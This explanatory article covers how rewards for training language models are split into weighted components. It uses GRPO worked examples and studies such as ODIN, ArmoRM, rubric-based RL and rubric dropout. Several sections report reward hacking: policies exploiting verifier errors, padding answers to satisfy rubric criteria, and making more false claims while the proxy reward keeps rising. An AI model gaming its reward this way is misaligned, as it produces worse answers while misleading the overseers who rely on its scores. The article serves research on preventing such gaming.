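# Splitting a reward into several objectives: weights, Pareto methods and the trade-offs that policies learn

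## How a policy is trained on more than one reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. For a language model, some procedure gives each response to a prompt a number, called the reward. Some tasks have an obvious reward, such as whether the solution to an equation is right. Most of what people want from an assistant is harder to score. A good answer to a medical question, for example, should be helpful, safe and true, and nobody has a formula that measures all three at once. Designers therefore often score such qualities separately and then combine the scores, because the training algorithm needs a single number for each response.

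The policy is the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response, so the policy gives each possible response a probability. A robot takes many actions and may receive a reward after each, whereas a language model in the standard set-up writes one response, receives one reward for all of it, and then gets an unrelated prompt.

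### Learning a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a model of people's preferences when there is no formula for the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that later work builds on. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce responses with high numbers.

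The comparisons themselves are simple. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book, give an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a current source, and the second answer is the preferred one. To turn such choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

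P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If one response scores a point higher than another, the reward model gives it about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The data don't determine where the scale's zero lies, because adding ten points to every response's score leaves every probability unchanged. (Ouyang and colleagues set zero at the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations.) A score of 0.7 from one reward model may therefore not represent the same level of performance as 0.7 from another.

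A reward model is also only an estimate, and the judgements behind it are noisy: the contractors who supplied the training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A policy under strong pressure to raise the estimate can drift into unusual responses that the reward model overrates. The usual restraint is a penalty on distance from a reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts. Instead of the reward alone, training maximises the average of

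r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref the reference. If training has doubled the probability of a response, the penalty on that response is 0.69β; if training has multiplied it by ten, the penalty is 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, hence the name KL penalty. A large β holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small β leaves more room to pursue reward.

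Ouyang and colleagues found that their policies got worse on some public language benchmarks. They recovered most of the lost performance by adding another term, with its own coefficient γ, that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text. So even a run with one reward model can trade several quantities against each other, at rates a designer picked.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

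The best-known list of qualities to score comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. It defines an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely as it can, and asks for missing details. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right degree of confidence, so claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory output, refuses to aid in dangerous acts, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

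Askell and colleagues chose "helpful, honest and harmless" as a standard for judging an assistant because the words are simple and memorable. They acknowledged that the words are ambiguous and that the best behaviour will involve a compromise between them. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most obviously when a user wants help with something harmful. The paper's experiments covered prompting and ways of modelling preferences, not training on a sum of three rewards. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) later applied reinforcement learning to helpfulness and harmlessness.

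Criteria can still conflict when a single reward model covers them all. Ouyang and colleagues, who used the same three criteria, had labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data. For the final evaluations, they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers really cared about. The reward model therefore learned one order of priorities while the evaluators applied another, and the difference did not appear as a number in the reward.

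### From a list of scores to one number

Splitting the reward brings such priorities into the open. Suppose a designer scores K qualities. Each separately scored part is a component (papers also use channel, dimension or objective), and the list of component scores that one response receives is its reward vector. An aggregation rule turns the vector into the single number used in training. By far the most familiar rule is the weighted sum, also known as linear scalarization:

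R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wK·rK

Here r1 to rK are the component scores and w1 to wK are fixed weights.

Take an invented case. A user asks whether it is safe to take a painkiller after drinking. The designer scores helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty from 0 to 1 and gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One response gives clear and careful advice but sounds much surer than the evidence allows, and its reward vector is (0.8, 0.9, 0.4). Its reward is

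R = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.40 + 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.75.

A second response is less useful but much franker about what doctors do not know. Its vector is (0.6, 0.9, 0.9), so its reward is 0.30 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.75, the same as the first response's. Training therefore favors neither response. A designer who thinks one is clearly better has to change the weights, the scores or the rule.

The component scores can come from reward models trained on human comparisons or, where a program can check the result, from automatic checkers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) separates rewards based on subjective human judgement from rewards for verifiable results, such as a final answer that matches the known one or code that passes its tests. Checkers can also give partial credit. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA,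 uses two components for a task in which a model calls external software tools. The format component is worth 0 or 1, and the correctness component runs from −3 to 3 according to how well the tool's name, parameter names and parameter contents match the reference.

Designers increasingly use a language model to judge qualities that no program can check. The model may compare two responses, as a human annotator would, or score one response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "warns about liver damage" or "recommends a pharmacist if in doubt". Lambert classifies rubrics as prompt-specific AI feedback. Each criterion can be a separate reward component, so one rubric may add a dozen entries to the reward vector.

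*DeepSeek-R1*, a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI on its reasoning model of that name, shows several of these sources in use together. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the first and simplest model, R1-Zero, learned from two components: an accuracy reward for a correct final answer and a format reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek-AI added the two with equal weight. For the final stage of the full model, the rule was again addition, with no coefficient in front of any term:

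Reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward came from the same rule-based checks as before. The general reward came from reward models for helpfulness and safety, plus a format term. To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek-AI had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge pairs of responses. It judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order to offset any bias towards the first one, and DeepSeek-AI kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The language reward was added because earlier versions had mixed English and Chinese, and it equalled the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the target language.

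DeepSeek-AI tested the effect of the language reward on a smaller model. The reasoning stayed in one language and mathematics scores held up, but coding performance fell slightly. The company accepted the loss to make the output more readable. It handled the older conflict between helpfulness and safety differently. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and the response received only the corresponding score. The two scores were never added together, so the balance between them depended on the mix of prompts and on the size of each reward model's scores.

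### Group relative policy optimization

Once each response has its single number, an algorithm uses these numbers to update the policy. A raw reward of 0.75 is not much use for this, because it may be a poor result on an easy prompt but an excellent one on a hard prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm Ouyang and colleagues used, therefore trains another network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect. This takes a lot of memory, since RLHF with PPO, as Wang and colleagues point out, keeps four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model.

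*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that uses less memory. GRPO drops the value model and compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. The procedure for one prompt is as follows.

1. Sample a group of G responses from the current policy. DeepSeek-R1's training used 16.
2. Score each response, which gives rewards R1 to RG.
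3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide each difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

The result is the advantage of response i:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R1, ..., RG)) / std(R1, ..., RG)

Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much any one response can contribute once its probability has moved far from what it was at sampling time, and a KL penalty applies as before. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI set the penalty's coefficient to only 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps.

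The painkiller example can serve as a group of four responses. The third gives a dose with no warning, and the fourth refuses to answer.

| Response | Helpful | Harmless | Honest | R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but overconfident | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Less useful but frank | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Dose without a warning | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −1.41 |

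The mean reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.141 (dividing by G − 1 under the root). Training pushes the first two responses up equally and the refusal down. It does not push the reckless answer either way, although a designer might want to eliminate that one first. Advantages depend on the other responses in the group. The same reckless response would have a positive advantage in a group of worse answers, and if all the responses score the same, their advantages are zero and the reward has no effect on the update.

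In the table, the designer adds up the components first and then applies GRPO to the total. Liu and colleagues describe this sequence as the default in recent work with several rewards. Some developers, including DeepSeek-AI for its later model V3.2, do not divide by the standard deviation, in order to reduce a bias related to question difficulty. Without this division, the advantages in the table would be 0.10, 0.10, 0 and −0.20.

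### The trained reward and the designer's intent

In the reckless answer, R, the number that training pushes up, diverges from the designer's intent, which is the ordering of behaviours that the designer would endorse on full inspection. R only approximates that ordering. Reward hacking occurs when R rises and the intended quality falls.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which training optimises, with a true reward, which stands for the intent. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

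J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, some move from one policy to another looks like an improvement by the proxy and is a deterioration in truth.

Their example of a cleaning robot also illustrates a weighted sum. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the proxy gives one point for each. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 proxy points, against 1 for the kitchen alone, but the owner values the attic and bedroom at 2.5 and the kitchen at 3. The reward has all the right components but is still hackable because the weights are wrong. If the true values were 1, 1.5 and 2, equal weights would be safe, because no set of rooms would score higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. In either case, a robot with time for all three rooms would clean them all, so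 the wrong weights matter only when it has to choose.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all policies that may act at random (which includes language models), two rewards escape hackability only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The definition is very strict, because one pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order is enough to make them hackable, even if training would never come near those policies. The researchers themselves call their definitions conservative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less demanding test from Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and it counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

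When DeepSeek-AI trained a policy with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The reward model had been trained only on non-reasoning questions, which may be why its score was a bad guide to the policy's programming ability. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this kind of failure to biases and errors in the reward model. DeepSeek-AI therefore used preference-based rewards in only the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 training steps, and avoided learned reward models altogether for reasoning tasks.

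## The argument that a split reward is harder to game

A single overall score gives a designer no way to tell how many points a response earned for its substance and how many it earned for being long or neatly formatted. Splitting the reward should make that difference visible and leave a policy fewer cheap ways to score well. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Each component is easier to specify and check than overall quality.
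2. A trick that raises one component costs something on another, or at least shows up there.
3. The list of components is complete enough that nothing important goes unscored.
4. The weights carry the designer's trade-offs into training.

None of these premises looks unreasonable. For example, "Does the answer warn about liver damage?" is an easier question than "Is this a good answer?" But the argument depends on all four. If a component is hard to check, the policy can game that component directly. If one trick raises several components together, adding them up rewards the trick more. And if the list omits something, the policy can sacrifice it. The premise about weights needs its own analysis because it depends on how training turns scores into updates, not on what the scores measure. The other three can be tested more directly.

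### Separating length from quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried the idea on verbosity, which they call the most common pattern of reward hacking in practice. Human raters tend to prefer longer responses, and reward models learn this preference from them. In the paper's test data, the preferred response was the longer one in 66% of pairs.

An ordinary reward model ends in a linear layer that converts the network's internal features into one score. ODIN has two such layers, or heads, which read the same features. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training fits the sum of the two to human comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model as usual, and also minimises

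|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. The expression reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head tracks length perfectly and the quality head has no correlation with it. A further term pushes the two heads to use different directions in the feature space. Then, before reinforcement learning starts, the researchers throw the length head away and train the policy on r_Q alone.

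They trained the reward model on 22,065 human comparisons, starting from Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. Its rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while its accuracy in predicting human choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained on ODIN beat policies of the same average length trained on the ordinary reward model, at all lengths of 210 tokens or more, even though the researchers gave the ordinary model extra tuning and an explicit length penalty. Eight college students who compared responses from length-matched policies also preferred ODIN's.

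For this one trick, the first two premises hold up well. A program can count tokens, and a separate head showed the reward that the model was giving for them. But the researchers knew which trick to look for, and they didn't remove it entirely. When humans had preferred the shorter response, the ordinary reward model agreed with them 39.3% of the time and ODIN 45.4%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

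ODIN is also an unusual example of a split reward, because the policy trains on only one component. The second score was most useful for removing the effect of length from the first. The closest thing to a weighted sum in the experiments was a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the token count from the reward, and it helped less than ODIN did.

### Nineteen named components

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) splits the reward much further. Its reward model, ArmoRM, has 19 components, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and code readability. The split was meant to let designers inspect what produced a score. For example, a designer who saw that 60% of a high score came from length and 40% from helpfulness could remove length from the calculation.

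The components come from eight datasets in which humans or language models had rated responses on named qualities. The researchers rescaled all the ratings to a range from 0 to 1. They then froze an existing Bradley-Terry reward model and fitted a linear layer that predicts the 19 ratings from its features. A small gating network takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to one. The weights can therefore change with the context, so that safety counts for much more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer than when a student wants help with algebra.

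ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. A reward model more than 40 times as large scored 89.3, and the Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's features scored 83.6. Most of the gain over the Bradley-Terry model came on difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while the score on ordinary chat fell slightly.

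This is decent evidence that a reward model can learn named components and that together they can reproduce people's choices better than one overall score. But ArmoRM also had the gating network and a good deal of extra data, so the components may not explain all of the improvement. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also didn't train a policy against ArmoRM. That would be a harder test than ranking existing responses, because training rewards a policy for exploiting any weakness it finds in the reward model.

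A result in the same work counts against the second premise. Most of the 19 components were highly correlated with verbosity. A longer answer tends to look more helpful, more correct and better explained, so padding raises many scores and lowers few. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from every component, choosing each multiple so that the correlation vanished on a reference dataset. This works on responses that resemble the reference data. But responses change during reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues point out that the relation between reward and length can change with them.

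### Training on attributes and preferences together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) state the second premise most clearly in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They argue that a policy scored on several attributes can't maximise the total by improving helpfulness while neglecting verbosity. Unlike the ArmoRM experiments, theirs included policy training. They trained small reward models on one distribution of prompts, optimised policies on another, and tracked both the proxy score from the reward model used in training and a gold score from a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement.

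Under PPO, ODIN's gold score fell because removing the points for length left the policy with other ways to exploit the reward. When an ordinary preference model was combined with a separately trained attribute model, the gold score rose steadily alongside the proxy. Scoring several qualities therefore gave more protection against exploitation than only removing length from the quality score.

The combination also failed in best-of-n sampling, where it did worse than the preference model alone. This procedure draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Zhang and colleagues say the attribute model was too weak. People can compare two responses quickly, but careful ratings of five attributes are slow and expensive to collect, so attribute datasets are smaller or rely on a language model's ratings. With one small base model, a reward model trained only on preferences scored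 64.2 on RewardBench and one trained only on attribute ratings scored 55.8, where guessing would give about 50. RewardBench measures overall preference, so it tests the components only indirectly, but the result still counts against the idea that the parts are easier to score than the whole. A lack of data may make the parts harder to learn even if they are easier to define.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose SMORM, which trains both kinds of head on the same features. One head learns from pairwise preferences and the other learns to predict the attribute ratings, and the training loss is the sum of their errors. Training them together improved both heads. The preference head's score on RewardBench rose from 64.2 to 71.0. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, the attribute head's score rose from 66.0 to 79.9. Policies trained on SMORM also reached higher gold scores than those trained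 on any of the alternatives, under both PPO and best-of-n sampling.

However, rewarding the policy with the preference head alone worked about as well as rewarding it with the average of both heads. Training on the attribute ratings had already improved the reward model's features. ODIN shows the same pattern. In both cases, much of the benefit of splitting the reward arises while the reward model is being trained, and the policy does not need the separate scores.

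Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why. Under their assumptions, a response's average attribute score is at least c times its preference score, minus a constant, so a response with a high preference score can't have a very low average attribute score. The theorem assumes that attribute ratings and preferences broadly agree, which is the easy case for a designer. The bound also applies only to the average, so a single attribute can still score very low.

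### Components that share errors

Several checks give much better protection than one only if they make different errors. If three checks each miss a trick 10% of the time, the trick gets past all three once in a thousand attempts when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they make the same errors, which is as often as it would get past a single check.

Reward models share many errors because they learn from similar data, often start from the same base model, and in many cases have picked up the same biases from human raters. Researchers have tried averaging the scores of several reward models, or taking the lowest. Chen and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who concluded that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

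Rubrics might avoid this problem because each criterion covers a different and fairly concrete question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study published in May 2026. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science prompts. A language model acting as verifier marked each criterion in a prompt's rubric as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but much more expensive to run. Three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses on the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

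Before training began, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. During training, the policy learned to exploit the remaining disagreements. Among the criteria for which it newly gained credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the share of new credits that the whole panel rejected stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

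A criterion that is easy to write can still be hard to check reliably. The verifiers' most frequent error was to give full credit when a response met only one of a criterion's two requirements, for example by warning about liver damage without giving the maximum dose. Verifiers also credited claims that a response had only implied, and accepted material on roughly the right topic in place of the specific point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but each type of error made up almost the same share of the total for both. (The researchers based these categories on descriptions written by GPT-5.4, which may account for some of the similarity.) A better verifier leaves fewer errors for a policy to exploit, but adding a second verifier of the same kind would probably leave many of them in place.

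### What happens to a quality that nobody scores

Even if every component is accurate and no trick goes unnoticed, the list may leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when it does.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise indefinitely. The person gives an agent a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes, and the agent keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can. The first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could still improve the proxy by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise a scored one, so the process would not have settled.

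This need not be a disaster, since an omitted attribute might matter very little. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. Suppose that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute has diminishing returns or becomes steadily harder to increase. Suppose also that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Then optimising the proxy eventually drives the person's utility below any given level.

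Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and that no quantity can fall below zero.

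| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy improves throughout. The true value also improves at first, which would reassure anyone watching, but then falls below where it started. In the simulation, scoring any possible pair of attributes led to a net loss in true value.

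The only conditions the theorems place on the proxy are that it is continuous and increases with each scored attribute. A split reward combined as a weighted sum with positive weights meets both, so no choice of weights makes up for an omitted attribute. Adding more components doesn't solve the problem either if the list is still incomplete. Going from three components to twenty helps only if the attributes still missing don't matter much or can't fall far.

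The theorems describe optimisation without a limit, but language models are rarely trained that far. A KL penalty and a fixed number of training steps both stop the process early, possibly near the middle row of the table. A better response may also improve scored and unscored qualities together, because they don't always compete for a fixed budget. The theoretical model still describes what to expect as optimisation gets stronger, and stopping early has its own drawback. Chen and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty kept responses from growing longer but also made them less likely to win against the starting model's.

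Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to make the agent hold all unmentioned attributes constant, which is hard to enforce when nobody has listed them. The other is to let the person change the proxy at regular intervals. At each step she scores the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they require, lets the agent improve them for a while, and then chooses again. If the agent doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough, each step makes her better off. On this view, the list of reward components should keep changing throughout training.

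### Winning on the rubric and losing without it

The second half of the study by Mahmoud and colleagues reports what looks very much like the omitted-attributes problem in a real training run. To reduce the effect of checking errors, they used the medical policy trained with the stronger verifier. The three frontier judges compared its responses with those of the original model, before training. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

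The judges also rated five qualities on a scale from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The science policy had a higher win rate but still won only 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the result to what rubrics contain. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was for being correct or for leaving something out. They attribute this imbalance to the difficulty of writing the second kind of criterion. An expert can list the facts that a good answer should mention, but it's much harder to list all the ways in which an answer could be bloated, misleading or subtly false. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from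 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

This seriously weakens the third premise. A rubric with dozens of criteria looks far more complete than "helpful, honest and harmless", yet it left out enough for training to make the answers worse. It also weakens the second premise, because padding should have lowered the score on another criterion and hardly did. The evidence is limited because the link between inclusion criteria and worse answers is a correlation, each configuration had one training run, and the rubric-free judges are language models with their own biases. But the same three judges reversed their verdict when the rubric was removed, so a difference between judges can't explain the reversal.

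### Rubric dropout

If a fixed list of criteria gives the policy a fixed target, one response is to vary the list during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), also largely from Scale AI, Yang, Guo and colleagues remove a fresh random selection of criteria from each rubric at every training step and compute the reward from those that remain, always at least three. GRPO compares the 16 responses to a prompt with one another, so all 16 are scored on the same reduced rubric. A stock phrase that satisfies "is well organised" then earns its point only at steps that keep that criterion, whereas a response that is better in many respects scores well whichever criteria remain.

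The researchers trained models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps both it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on test prompts with rubrics that it had never met in training. The score from GPT-4o-mini is the proxy and the one from Claude is the gold score. Without dropout, the gold score of the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy went on rising to 72%. In science the fall was much steeper, at 21.5 points from peak to step 600. Dropping about half the criteria gave these results for the 8-billion-parameter policies, in per cent:

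| Domain and method | Peak gold score | Mean gold score, steps 400–600 | Mean gap between proxy and gold | Reward on training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 97.6 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 94.8 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

Dropout barely changes the best score a policy reaches. It slows the deterioration afterwards, but the science policy trained with dropout still lost 16.4 points from its peak. The reward on training prompts is nearly the same in all cases, so a designer who watched only that number would have no reason to prefer one policy to another.

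The medical gain is also small compared with the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of these dropout settings, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% with no dropout. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, though it comes from a single run.

Dropout works less well when several criteria in a rubric check for the same thing. One medical rubric had four criteria that all concerned naming a childhood elbow injury and its usual age range. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one still rewards the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which raised the gold score of the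 8-billion-parameter policies by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. This matters for the second premise because a rubric of 30 criteria may contain far fewer than 30 separate checks.

Dropout helps protect a split reward when a policy can satisfy some criteria easily, but it can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria produced a slightly worse policy than dropping none, and the researchers suspect that the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Their gold judge also used a rubric, though not the one used in training. They did not repeat the comparison in which judges have no rubric, where Mahmoud and colleagues' trained policy had done so badly.

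## What a weight does, as stated and in effect

The argument for splitting a reward assumes that training will follow the trade-offs the designer sets with the weights. As stated, two weights set an exchange rate between their components. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and brevity a weight of 0.2, a response that loses one point of correctness must gain four points of brevity to keep the same reward. In general, one point of component i is worth w_i / w_j points of component j. Only the ratio affects how responses are ranked, so weights of 8 and 2 would give the same ranking.

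The rate is in points, so it means little without knowing the scales. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a response can gain at most one point of brevity, which makes up for a quarter of a point of correctness. But if someone rescores brevity from 0 to 10 without changing the weights, a very short wrong answer can beat a long correct one.

In the painkiller example, honesty had a weight of 0.2 and helpfulness a weight of 0.5. Half a point of honesty was therefore worth a fifth of a point of helpfulness, which is why the first two responses tied. A weighted sum lets a designer see this exchange rate, even if she disagrees with it.

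### Checking the rate against judgement

Driving is a good test case because most people have firm views about how much progress is worth a crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars, and examines ten of them in detail. It compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave a higher score to the car that crashed.

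It's easy to set a penalty too low. Suppose a reward gives one point per kilometre of progress and subtracts five for a crash. On a 20-kilometre trip, crashing halfway scores 10 − 5 = 5, while staying parked scores 0. The penalty would have to exceed ten points for staying parked to score higher.

Getting the order right isn't enough, so Knox and colleagues also worked out how often a car could crash before it would score better by not driving at all. Write G for the total reward of a trip and p for the probability that the trip succeeds. Driving and staying parked earn the same on average when

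G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

With a penalty of 50 points in the invented example, this becomes 0 = 20p − 40(1 − p), so p is 2/3. On average, the car completes two trips for every crash, and each crash happens halfway through another trip, so it crashes once every 50 kilometres. This matches the exchange rate of 50 points for a crash against one point for a kilometre. A designer who would tolerate one crash in a million kilometres needs a penalty of a million points.

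The published rewards fell far short of this. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 (on the researchers' rough estimate) and still score as well as a parked car. One of the nine was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world standards.

Lenient penalties have a reasonable defence, which is that a car that has barely learned to steer crashes constantly, and under a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves. But the leniency doesn't seem to have been planned. All eight teams that described their design process had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or components by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Weights found this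 way partly reflect the algorithm and the length of the runs used for tuning, and they may stop working when either changes.

Overlapping components also make the trade-off rate harder to read from the weights. If one component penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, a collision that dents the bumper lowers the reward twice, and neither weight alone shows the full penalty.

### Training on the wrong rates

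Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran some of the first systematic experiments on the effects of wrong weights. They built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Four were cases of misweighting, in which the faulty reward has the same components as the true reward but gets their relative importance wrong. The other five measured the wrong quantities, or measured the right ones in too few places.

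The researchers trained networks of increasing size on each proxy and checked whether the true reward fell. It fell for four of the five other faults but for only one of the four misweightings, a traffic reward that penalised lane changes too lightly. In that case, the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour beyond a certain network size, and the true reward dropped sharply.

In Riverraid, one of the three cases that had appeared harmless, the true reward was for staying alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Larger networks did no harm, but with longer training the two rewards rose together for a while and then the true one declined.

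These experiments used small networks in simulators, and the researchers chose the wrong weights, so the one-in-four figure doesn't estimate how often misweighting harms a language model. The results fit Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot example, where wrong weights mattered only when the robot had to choose between rooms. The relative weights hardly matter while a policy can still improve on every objective at once.

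### Why the spread of scores matters

A weight may match the designer's judgement and still influence training much more or less than she expects. Because GRPO compares responses only within a group, a harmlessness score that is the same for every response in the group has no effect on training, whatever its weight. A component's effective weight therefore depends on how much its scores vary within the group.

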